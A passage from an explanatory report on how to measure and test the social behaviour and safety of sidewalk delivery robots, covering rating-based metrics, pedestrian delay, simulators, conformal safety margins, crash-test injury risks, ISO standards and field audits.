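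The researchers compared the ratings with 11 scores: travel time, path length, total turning, average speed, closest distance, the share of time in each of Hall's four zones, and two versions of social work, the score based on the social force model. A program sorted the runs into two groups by their scores, then sorted them again by their ratings. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two groupings agreed. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance would predict.

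With all 11 scores, agreement was −0.04, no better than chance. The researchers then tried all 2,047 possible combinations of scores. The best reached 0.54, using average speed, closest distance, time in the intimate and personal zones, and social work per second. This suggests that adding scores can make an evaluation worse if some of them have little to do with what people notice. But 0.54 is probably too high. With so many combinations and only 24 runs, some would match well by luck, and the researchers didn't test the best combination on new runs.

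Individual scores matched some ratings better than others. Closest distance and time in Hall's zones were related to ratings of how unobtrusive and friendly the robot seemed and how well it anticipated collisions. Only travel time was clearly related to smoothness, although the researchers had expected total turning to reflect it. Social work had no strong relationship with any single rating. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that the controller built on social forces treated people better, since that claim rested partly on its lower social work score.

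The viewers weren't bystanders, and Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that an animation leaves out the feeling of sharing a space with a robot. For *RESONATE*, the group instead asked 30 people to rate runs they had taken part in, including runs in which the robot failed. That is closer to a bystander's experience, but the participants were all between 20 and 40, and three-quarters were men.

### A score learned from ratings

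Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, tried to replace the formulas with a learned score. They gathered 4,427 robot trips in rooms between 6 and 10 m across, 182 real and the rest simulated. They also made variants of the trips by removing walls. Raters watched each trip from above, read a short description of the robot's task and moved a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1).

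Forty-nine people took part, but the researchers kept the ratings of only 22. They dropped 15 people who hadn't answered all the control questions, and others who contradicted themselves or disagreed too much with the group. This left 4,402 rated trips. They trained a neural network, SN26, on most of the trips and tested it on 211 others.

The table compares several scores with the human ratings. A linear correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a rank correlation measures how similar the order of the trips is in the two sets. Both run from −1 to 1. With 211 trips, values between about −0.14 and 0.14 could easily arise by chance.

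| Score | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score (SN26) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Reached goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Share of trip with someone within 0.4 m | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Lowest time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Closest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |

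SN26 matched the ratings much better than any single formula did. Its average error was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the control questions, which many people had rated, its average error was 0.05 when compared with their mean rating. Part of the 0.16 is therefore probably individual taste, which no score could predict.

The two results for closest distance are compatible. The rank correlation of 0.40 suggests that raters tended to prefer trips in which the robot kept farther away. The linear correlation is near zero, probably because extra distance stops mattering once the robot is far enough away, as in the Eindhoven comfort experiments. A planner that always maximized distance would lose time and gain little approval.

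SN26 also takes the robot's task into account. When the description said that a robot was looking for a fire extinguisher because of a fire, the network gave very low scores to slow trips and penalized close passes less. This means whoever writes the description influences the score. An operator that described every food delivery as urgent might get better scores for passing people closely.

For now, the network makes limited use of that context. Removing urgency raised its error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing success, collisions or closeness raised it to about 0.19. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues think this is partly because the language model that converted the descriptions into numbers was inconsistent. They present SN26 as a demonstration and want a larger dataset before anyone uses such a score as a standard.

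For sidewalks, the way raters were selected is a bigger concern. Dropping raters who disagree with the group removes careless answers, but it can also remove people with unusual needs. A wheelchair user who marked down every narrow pass might look unreliable. The dataset records raters' age, gender and country but not whether they have a disability, so nobody can check whether this happened. The network's inputs include how close the robot came to people, but not how far anyone moved aside or how long they waited.

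### The bystander's detour and delay

Among Francis and colleagues' recommended scores, only aggregated time directly includes other people's progress. It is the time that a group of cooperating agents takes for all of them to reach their goals. If that group includes the robot, a robot that saves ten seconds by costing a pedestrian ten seconds may leave the total unchanged, so the score needs splitting between them. A more direct measure for each person would be:

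delay = time taken − time the person would have taken without the robot

The same subtraction works for the length of the person's path. Nobody can observe the second quantity, but researchers could estimate it from how fast the person was walking before the encounter, or from how long people take on the same stretch when no robot is there.

Stratton and colleagues could measure people's progress more easily because their volunteers had a task. Besides counting goals, they measured how much each person turned away from their goal per meter walked, and how much they sped up or slowed down. These measures could detect a swerve or an interrupted stride even when nobody complained. On a sidewalk, researchers don't know where people are headed, so a woman who turns toward a shop door may be going in rather than avoiding the robot.

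Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, offer a way to calculate who did the avoiding. At each moment, their software predicts how close the centers of the robot and the person will come if neither changes speed or direction. It then calculates:

conflict = N × max(0, 1 − predicted distance / (r₁ + r₂))

The part after N is 1 if they are heading straight at each other and 0 if they will just miss. N rises from 0 to 1 over the 12 seconds before their closest approach, since people don't react to someone far away. Each party's responsibility is the share of the total conflict it removed by changing its movement. Engagement is the share it added, so a robot that cut across a scooter's path, as in West Hollywood, would score high on engagement.

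For example, suppose a robot and a walker are heading straight at each other, and r₁ + r₂ is 0.55 m. The walker shifts enough that their centers would pass 0.22 m apart, which removes 40% of the conflict. Almost immediately, the robot moves over and removes the remaining 60%. The walker's responsibility is then about 40% and the robot's about 60%. A city whose law requires robots to yield could ask for the robot's responsibility to be close to 100%.

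In simulated head-on encounters, the formula gave sensible results. The person's share was 100% when only the person moved aside, and each had 50% when both reacted in the same way. Probst and colleagues stress that the shares need interpretation. Someone who does nothing while a robot overtakes from behind has a share of zero but has done nothing wrong. They tested the formula only in simulation. It measures how much conflict each party removes, not how much effort that takes, so a walker's half-step and a wheelchair user's awkward turn get the same share if they remove the same amount of conflict. Conflict also falls to zero once the two are on course to just miss each other, so the formula can't replace a measure of comfort.

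### Being blocked

A robot that stands on a curb ramp scores well on many common metrics. It has no collisions and no jerk, and if a wheelchair user stops in the road a meter away, its minimum distance is acceptable too. Francis and colleagues include the time a robot spends stalled, but that doesn't distinguish waiting on the ramp from waiting at the edge of a plaza.

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* introduces a yielding score, which could make the problem worse. The score is the share of time that the robot is stopped or nearly stopped while someone is in a zone in front of it. It helps detect a robot that pushes forward, but the robot that kept Emily Ackerman off the ramp in Pittsburgh would have received the maximum score for as long as she was in that zone. Probst and colleagues' formula doesn't help either, because it divides by the relative speed of the two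 parties, which is zero when both stand still.

A better score would measure whether the robot leaves people enough space, as well as its speed. An operator could count the seconds when its robot left less than, say, 0.9 m of clear width while someone was waiting or approaching, and list every stop on a ramp separately. The robot's map and position log contain much of this information. The operator would still have to identify people who turned back before reaching the robot, which may be difficult because they may leave no sign that they wanted to pass.

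### Who bears the burden

Even when delay is measured perfectly, the average may not show who was delayed. If one robot delays 60 people by half a second each, and another delays a wheelchair user by 30 seconds and 59 other people not at all, the average delay is half a second in both cases. Most people would barely notice a half-second delay, but a 30-second delay might make the wheelchair user miss a bus.

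None of the scores that Francis and colleagues recommend measures how burdens are spread across people. Their advice to publish distributions helps if researchers apply it to people as well as trips, because a histogram of delays would show the 30 seconds. It still wouldn't show that the same group of people experienced most of the long delays. To show that, operators would have to report results separately for people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, and for children and older people.

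Software can't yet reliably break results down by type of pedestrian. Judging by the Montreal tests, it would count many people with canes as ordinary pedestrians. Human observers could classify people more accurately from a sample of video, though this would reduce those people's privacy somewhat. Disabled residents could also keep their own record of encounters, including trips when they took another route because a robot might be in the way.

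## How can a robot be tested before and after it reaches the street?

A robot's score depends on the encounters used to test it. Developers usually begin with simulated people, move on to volunteers in staged encounters, and then try the robot in public. Simulations are cheap and can't hurt anyone, but simulated people do only what their programmers expected. Street trials test the robot around real bystanders, who can be injured if it makes a mistake.

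### Simulated pedestrians

In many simulators, pedestrians are disks that follow ORCA or the social force model, or replay recorded walks. Disks are no use for testing a robot that navigates by camera, so Huang and colleagues built SONG (July 2026), a platform with 1,000 lifelike scenes and 500 human figures. They made 195 of the figures from recordings of real people and the other 305 from AI-generated pictures.

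A language model uses a labeled map of the scene to create errands for the figures, such as walking from a reception desk to a workstation. Other software discards errands that the layout makes impossible, plans all the routes together so that the figures avoid each other, and generates their body movements.

Because these routes are fixed, SONG strictly tests whether a robot can do all the avoiding, but it can't show how much room people would have made or whether they would have minded. A robot can also do badly on the test because of collisions it could hardly prevent. People steering the simulated robot by its camera view hit a simulated pedestrian in 18.5% of the hard episodes, perhaps partly because the robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s and the pedestrians walked at up to 1 m/s.

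Simulation is good at isolating the causes of a robot's failures. Four learned policies reached their goal in only 12.5% to 21.5% of the easy episodes. When Huang and colleagues removed all the people, the policies still succeeded only 23% to 41% of the time, so much of their failure had nothing to do with pedestrians.

It is harder to show that good results in a simulator carry over to the street. Huang and colleagues trained one policy further on about 2,000 trips from SONG and ran it on a four-legged robot, with one or two people walking toward it. Its success rate rose from 10% to 20% with one person and from 5% to 10% with two. They see this as support for the platform's realism, but each setting had only 20 trials, so the robot succeeded two more times with one person and once more with two, which could easily be luck. A simulator test can rule out a robot that keeps hitting people,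 but a robot that passes may still not be ready for the street.

### Scenario cards

Before testing a robot with volunteers, researchers must decide which encounters to stage. Francis and colleagues propose describing each one on a scenario card. The card should be exact enough for another laboratory to repeat the encounter or find it in street recordings, but loose enough to allow surprises, such as a pedestrian who stops to answer the phone. They fill in a card for a head-on meeting, which they call "frontal approach". The right-hand column below applies the same format to a wheelchair user at a curb cut, an illustration that isn't from their paper.

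| | Frontal approach | Wheelchair user at a curb cut (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A robot and a person approach each other head-on | A robot waits to cross a road while a wheelchair user crosses toward the same ramp |
| Place | Any space wide enough for both to pass | A crossing with a walk signal and one ramp, 1.2 m wide, at each end |
| Robot's task | Go from one side of the space to the other | Cross the road in the opposite direction |
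| Person's task | Go the opposite way | Reach the sidewalk before the signal ends |
| Success | Robot arrives, no collisions | Ramp and turning space clear before the person arrives; robot crosses afterwards |
| Quality | Comfort, politeness | Person's delay compared with a crossing without a robot; person's own rating |
| Ideal outcome | Robot goes around the person in a socially acceptable way | Person crosses as if the robot weren't there |
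| Failures | Collision; robot runs out of time | Collision; robot stops on the ramp or just behind it; person has to slow down, wait or use another ramp |
| How to spot it in recordings | Both face and move toward each other, with room to pass | Person in the road is heading for a ramp that the robot is on or approaching |

An encounter counts as a frontal approach only if there is room to pass, so a robot could do well in every such test without ever meeting someone on a path so narrow that the robot has to back up. The card also doesn't list a pedestrian having to step off the path as a failure, although politeness ratings might reflect it.

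On the curb-cut card, a robot fails if it stops in the wrong place, even if it stops safely, so the robot that kept Emily Ackerman off a ramp in Pittsburgh would have failed. Testers could also shift the ramp by a meter in the robot's map to reproduce the fault that Starship reported there. They would need a closed course with a working signal and no traffic, and wheelchair users to help design and take part in the test.

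A few successful runs say little about rare failures. If a robot fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successful runs in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that fails in 14% of staged runs still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 of them without failing. Twenty clean runs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 14%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs. Staged scenarios are more useful for checking that a known fault hasn't come back after a software update.

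### The RESONATE testbed

In November 2026, Trepella and colleagues published results from RESONATE, a testbed in which different planners drive the same robot through the same staged encounters. The test area in Turin measures 4 by 5 m, and the wheeled robot moves at up to 0.6 m/s, about a third of a delivery robot's usual speed. Ten cameras track, with errors of about a millimeter, the robot and the volunteers, who wear reflective markers around their necks.

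The team ran eight planners through eight scenarios, five times each, for 320 runs. The scenarios included passing, overtaking, three kinds of crossing, a narrow turn and a room with three people. In the last scenario, a "curious person" deliberately kept blocking the robot from about half a meter away.

Four of the ten metrics measure the robot's progress: success rate, path length, travel time and total turning. The others are the average closest distance to a person, social work per second, and the share of time in each of Hall's four zones. Volunteers also rated the robot from 1 to 5 on safety, friendliness, how naturally it moved and how well it anticipated people.

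The robot reached its goal in 278 runs. It ran out of time in 24, hit a person in seven, and collided with its surroundings or had a navigation fault in the other 11. DWA, a standard ROS planner, was the most reliable when it had a cost layer around people, succeeding in all 40 of its runs. Trepella and colleagues consider MPPI with a social force cost the best compromise between reliability, efficiency and people's ratings.

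The narrow turn shows why a testbed needs both measurements and ratings. The robot had to turn into a passage as someone was coming out of it.

| Planner | Reached goal | Average closest distance | Naturalness | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 60% | 0.50 m | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| MPPI with social force cost | 100% | 0.52 m | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| DWA with cost layer | 100% | 0.50 m | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| DWA with social force cost | 20% | 0.83 m | 1.0 | 2.4 |

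DWA with the social force cost kept the greatest distance from people of all eight planners, but it failed in four of its five runs because the robot got stuck in the passage after stopping in the corner just as the person appeared. It also received the lowest possible naturalness score. A test that measured only distance would have ranked this planner first.

With five runs per combination, most of the differences between planners could be due to chance. After Trepella and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant difference left in the human ratings was the low naturalness score in the narrow turn. They describe the other rankings as tendencies.

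The tracking cameras also gave the robot everyone's position, so the tests can't show whether it would fail to notice a person or a cane. The paper mentions no wheelchair users or children among the volunteers. RESONATE can show how a planner handles adults at low speed when it has their exact positions, which is reasonable to check before trying anything harder.

### A safety margin with a stated error rate

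Even a good planner relies on predictions that are sometimes wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin with a known chance of being too small.

Suppose a developer has recordings of 19 encounters. In each one, the software predicted where the person would walk over the next few seconds, and the error is the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the k-th as the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the formula for k:

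k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

N is the number of past encounters and α is the accepted error rate. With 19 encounters and an error rate of 10%, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.5 m, the margin is 0.5 m, even if the largest error was 0.9 m.

If the next encounter is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when all the errors are ordered by size. In 18 of those ranks, the error is no larger than the margin, so the person stays within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds whatever pattern the errors follow. Stricter margins need more data, and one that fails at most 1% of the time requires at least 99 earlier encounters.

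The planner then adds the margin to the gap it must keep. The 1.8 m sidewalk described earlier leaves only 0.5 m between robot and walker, so a 0.5 m margin uses all of it. If the margin is a hard constraint, the robot can't pass.

The 90% is also an average over everyone. If one person in 20 uses a wheelchair, the margin could be too small for every wheelchair user while the overall error rate stays under 10%. A developer can calculate a separate margin for wheelchair users, but needs enough recordings of them and software that recognizes them.

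The method assumes that the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would make no statistical difference. A crowd that reacts to the robot can break this assumption. Suppose a developer records people around a slow robot and finds that a small margin is enough. With that margin, the robot passes people closer and faster, so they jump aside in ways the recordings don't contain. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift, because the robot's own change in behavior causes it. They note that most conformal methods for robots assume that the people nearby don't react.

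Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a vehicle and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They aimed for the pedestrian to stay within the margin on 90% of trips. When the margin was based on pedestrians who ignored the vehicle, about 0.54 m, the pedestrian stayed within it on almost no trips. This made the stated error rate meaningless, although leaving the margin didn't mean being hit, since the pedestrian was backing away.

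Their remedy is to change the vehicle's behavior in steps and widen the margin before each one:

new margin = q + β × c

Here q is the margin calculated from the latest trips, c is how much the vehicle's planned movements are about to change, and β is an upper limit on how strongly people respond to such a change. This restored the 90%, and the margin settled at about 0.78 m. But each step used 1,000 simulated trips, and an operator would have to estimate β for real pedestrians. A toddler or a startled guide dog might respond far more strongly than the adults in the recordings.

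Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, adjust the margin continuously instead. It grows when people stray outside it more often than intended and shrinks when they don't. The planner proposes a movement, and a separate check accepts it only if it respects the margin. If it doesn't, the robot looks for an acceptable way to slow down, turn or hold its position. If it finds none, it brakes anyway and logs that it couldn't confirm that braking was safe. The share of moments when the robot is too close to someone then has an upper limit:

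too close ≤ δ + r + m + u

δ is the target error rate, r is a term that shrinks toward zero over time, m is the share of moments when the robot's software misses a person, and u is the share when it can't confirm any movement as safe. With δ at 5%, m at 2% and u at 3%, the long-run limit is 10%, twice the target.

Guo and colleagues deserve credit for including missed people and unsafe stops in the guarantee, because many safety arguments assume that neither happens. But the guarantee is a long-run average, so a robot could meet it despite driving badly outside a school for ten minutes, if it had driven perfectly on empty streets all morning.

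### What a collision does to a body

No margin prevents every collision, so testers also need to know how badly a collision would injure someone. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) crashed a mobility device into dummies at a Swiss car-testing center. The device weighed 60 kg empty, similar to some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. The child dummy weighed 15 kg and was the size of a three- to five-year-old. The adult dummy represented an average American man.

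| Impact | Device | Speed | Estimated injury risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's chest | 60 kg | 11 km/h | 32%, serious |
| Child's chest | 133 kg | 11 km/h | 51%, serious |
| Child's head | 133 kg | 11 km/h | 14%, serious |
| Adult's lower leg | 133 kg | 11 km/h | 33%, broken shin |
| Adult's lower leg | 133 kg | 5.4 km/h | 15%, broken shin |

At 5.4 km/h and below, direct impacts to the child's head and chest carried no significant risk of serious injury. The 50% chest risk in the paper's summary is for the 133 kg device, and the figure for a 60 kg robot is 32%.

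These are speeds at impact, and they include the pedestrian's own. If a robot traveling at 6 km/h hit a child walking toward it at 5 km/h and neither slowed down, the impact speed would be 11 km/h.

Speed matters much more than weight when a robot hits a child's head. The severity depends on the effective mass, m:

m = 1 / (1/m_robot + 1/m_head)

In a collision with the dummy's 2.7 kg head, the effective mass is 2.4 kg for a 20 kg robot and 2.7 kg for a 250 kg one. A robot more than 12 times as heavy therefore adds only 12% to the collision energy at the same speed, while doubling the speed quadruples it. The kinetic energy of the whole robot therefore exaggerates the effect of weight on head injuries. Weight made more difference to the chest, and a heavy robot can also crush or run over someone, which these tests didn't measure.

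In simulations based on the tests, children aged 3 to 12 faced a 5% risk of skull fracture in impacts at about 5 km/h. A rubber cover reduced the head's peak acceleration by up to 82% compared with harder plastics. Operators could add such covers without affecting delivery times.

Falls were dangerous at every speed. In 7 of the 14 tests with the child dummy and one of the three falls with the adult dummy, hitting the concrete would have caused a serious head injury. Many people would do better than the dummies, which can't put out a hand or regain their balance, but a frail person might not.

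The estimates for children are uncertain because Paez-Granados and Billard had to scale them from adult injury data. They set the device's hard nylon front plate at the height of the head, chest or leg, but a knee-high robot would usually hit a small child below the head. The tests also can't measure how often robots hit people. A city can still use the results to set a speed limit near schools, because they indicate how much harm a few extra kilometers per hour can do.

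### Standards on the way

A manufacturer that wants an agreed safety test can turn to ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for service robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A second edition is due to replace it. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the new edition bases its requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch. It also adds material on functional safety, meaning whether protective systems such as emergency braking work when needed. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in mid-2026.

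The standard has a gap for sidewalk robots, which have to cross roads. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), states that it contains no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic. A robot could have fully met that draft without anyone testing whether it can read a walk signal, which is what went wrong in Tallinn.

The ISO 4448 series deals specifically with robots in public areas, but most of it is unfinished. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) gives an overview of how robots and people might share sidewalks and curbsides. It is a technical report, so it doesn't set requirements. Work on Part 2, about operating concepts, began in October 2025, according to *Intelligent transport systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

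Part 3 may matter most to bystanders. According to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 3*, it covers how a robot anticipates risks at middle distance, including ways to measure its awareness of the situation. That could apply to a robot deciding whether to enter a narrow stretch before someone else does. DIN gives May 2026 as the start of the project, so a city can't yet require robots to comply with the standard. Part 10, on whether a sidewalk suits robots at all, was still only a proposal in late 2024, according to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 10*.

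### Clean records among colleagues

After laboratory tests and before street use, many companies let a robot drive around their own offices or campus for months. The record from those months can be badly misleading if the developers have learned to keep clear of the robot. This had probably happened with the robots that Francis and colleagues say later hit visitors.

This effect can be large. Suppose a robot and a person are on a collision course 1,000 times, and the robot fails to avoid 4% of the people who don't move. If the people are developers who move aside 95% of the time, the robot has to avoid the other 50 and hits about two. If they are visitors who move aside half the time, it has to avoid 500 and hits about 20, so the same software looks ten times as dangerous.

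Familiarity also affects people's opinions. Francis and colleagues report that the staff who looked after the robots every day were the most forgiving of errors, followed by robotics researchers and then newcomers. The people who spend the most time with a robot are therefore poorly placed to judge whether it is ready.

A company can reduce the problem by recruiting people who have never met its robot, noting how many encounters each has had, and recording who moved first. If collisions become rarer while people move aside more often, the robot may not have improved. Volunteers stop being newcomers after a few encounters, so the company has to keep finding new ones. Even then, these tests won't reproduce the surprise of turning a corner and finding a robot there.

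### Checking robots that are already at work

Francis and colleagues note that field studies capture the most natural behavior but are the most expensive and potentially the most dangerous tests. This is a good reason to release robots in stages. An operator could start with a few robots on wide sidewalks in daylight, and add narrow streets, darkness and snow only after meeting targets agreed with the city. Permits with an end date, like Chicago's, make it easier to stop the rollout.

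A pilot without serious injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If delivery robots seriously injured someone once every 100,000 miles on average, they would still have about a 74% chance of covering 30,000 miles, roughly Chicago's total for 2025, without a serious injury. A pilot is much better for measuring common events such as forced detours, blocked ramps and emergency stops, so a city should base its targets on those. Staff who walk beside the robots during a pilot can prevent accidents but may also affect how much room people give the robots, so the operator needs to repeat the measurements without them.

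Remote operators can hide a robot's weaknesses in the same way. If a person takes over at every difficult crossing, a clean record partly reflects that person's skill, and it may not last when the company asks each operator to watch more robots. A city could ask for the number of interventions per mile, the reasons for them and how long the robot waited for help. The slowest responses matter most. Suppose a robot is stuck on a curb ramp with 10 seconds left on the walk signal, and the operator takes 15 seconds to respond. A wheelchair user who needs that ramp will still be in the road when the light turns green for cars. Inspectors could test response times by triggering requests for help at unannounced times.

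After an incident, investigators need a log of what the software detected and predicted, which movement it chose, which version was running and whether a person was in control. This log could show whether the Tallinn robot failed to detect the bus or predicted that it would stop. Engineers can also replay the incident in simulation with corrected software. But the recorded people won't react to the robot's new movements, so a successful replay doesn't prove that the correction would have worked. The operator should also rerun its earlier scenario tests, since a change that keeps robots away from glass shelters could make them pass closer to people.

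A robot's log omits the people the robot failed to detect. Finding them requires independent footage of the same street, such as video from pole-mounted cameras like those Gehrke and colleagues used in Arizona. An outside auditor could film a few crossings for a week, without telling the operator which ones, and compare the people in the footage with those in the robots' logs. If the footage shows 200 people with canes or wheelchairs passing close to robots and the logs include only 150 of them, the software missed a quarter. The auditor could also use the footage to count forced detours and blocked ramps, then delete it.
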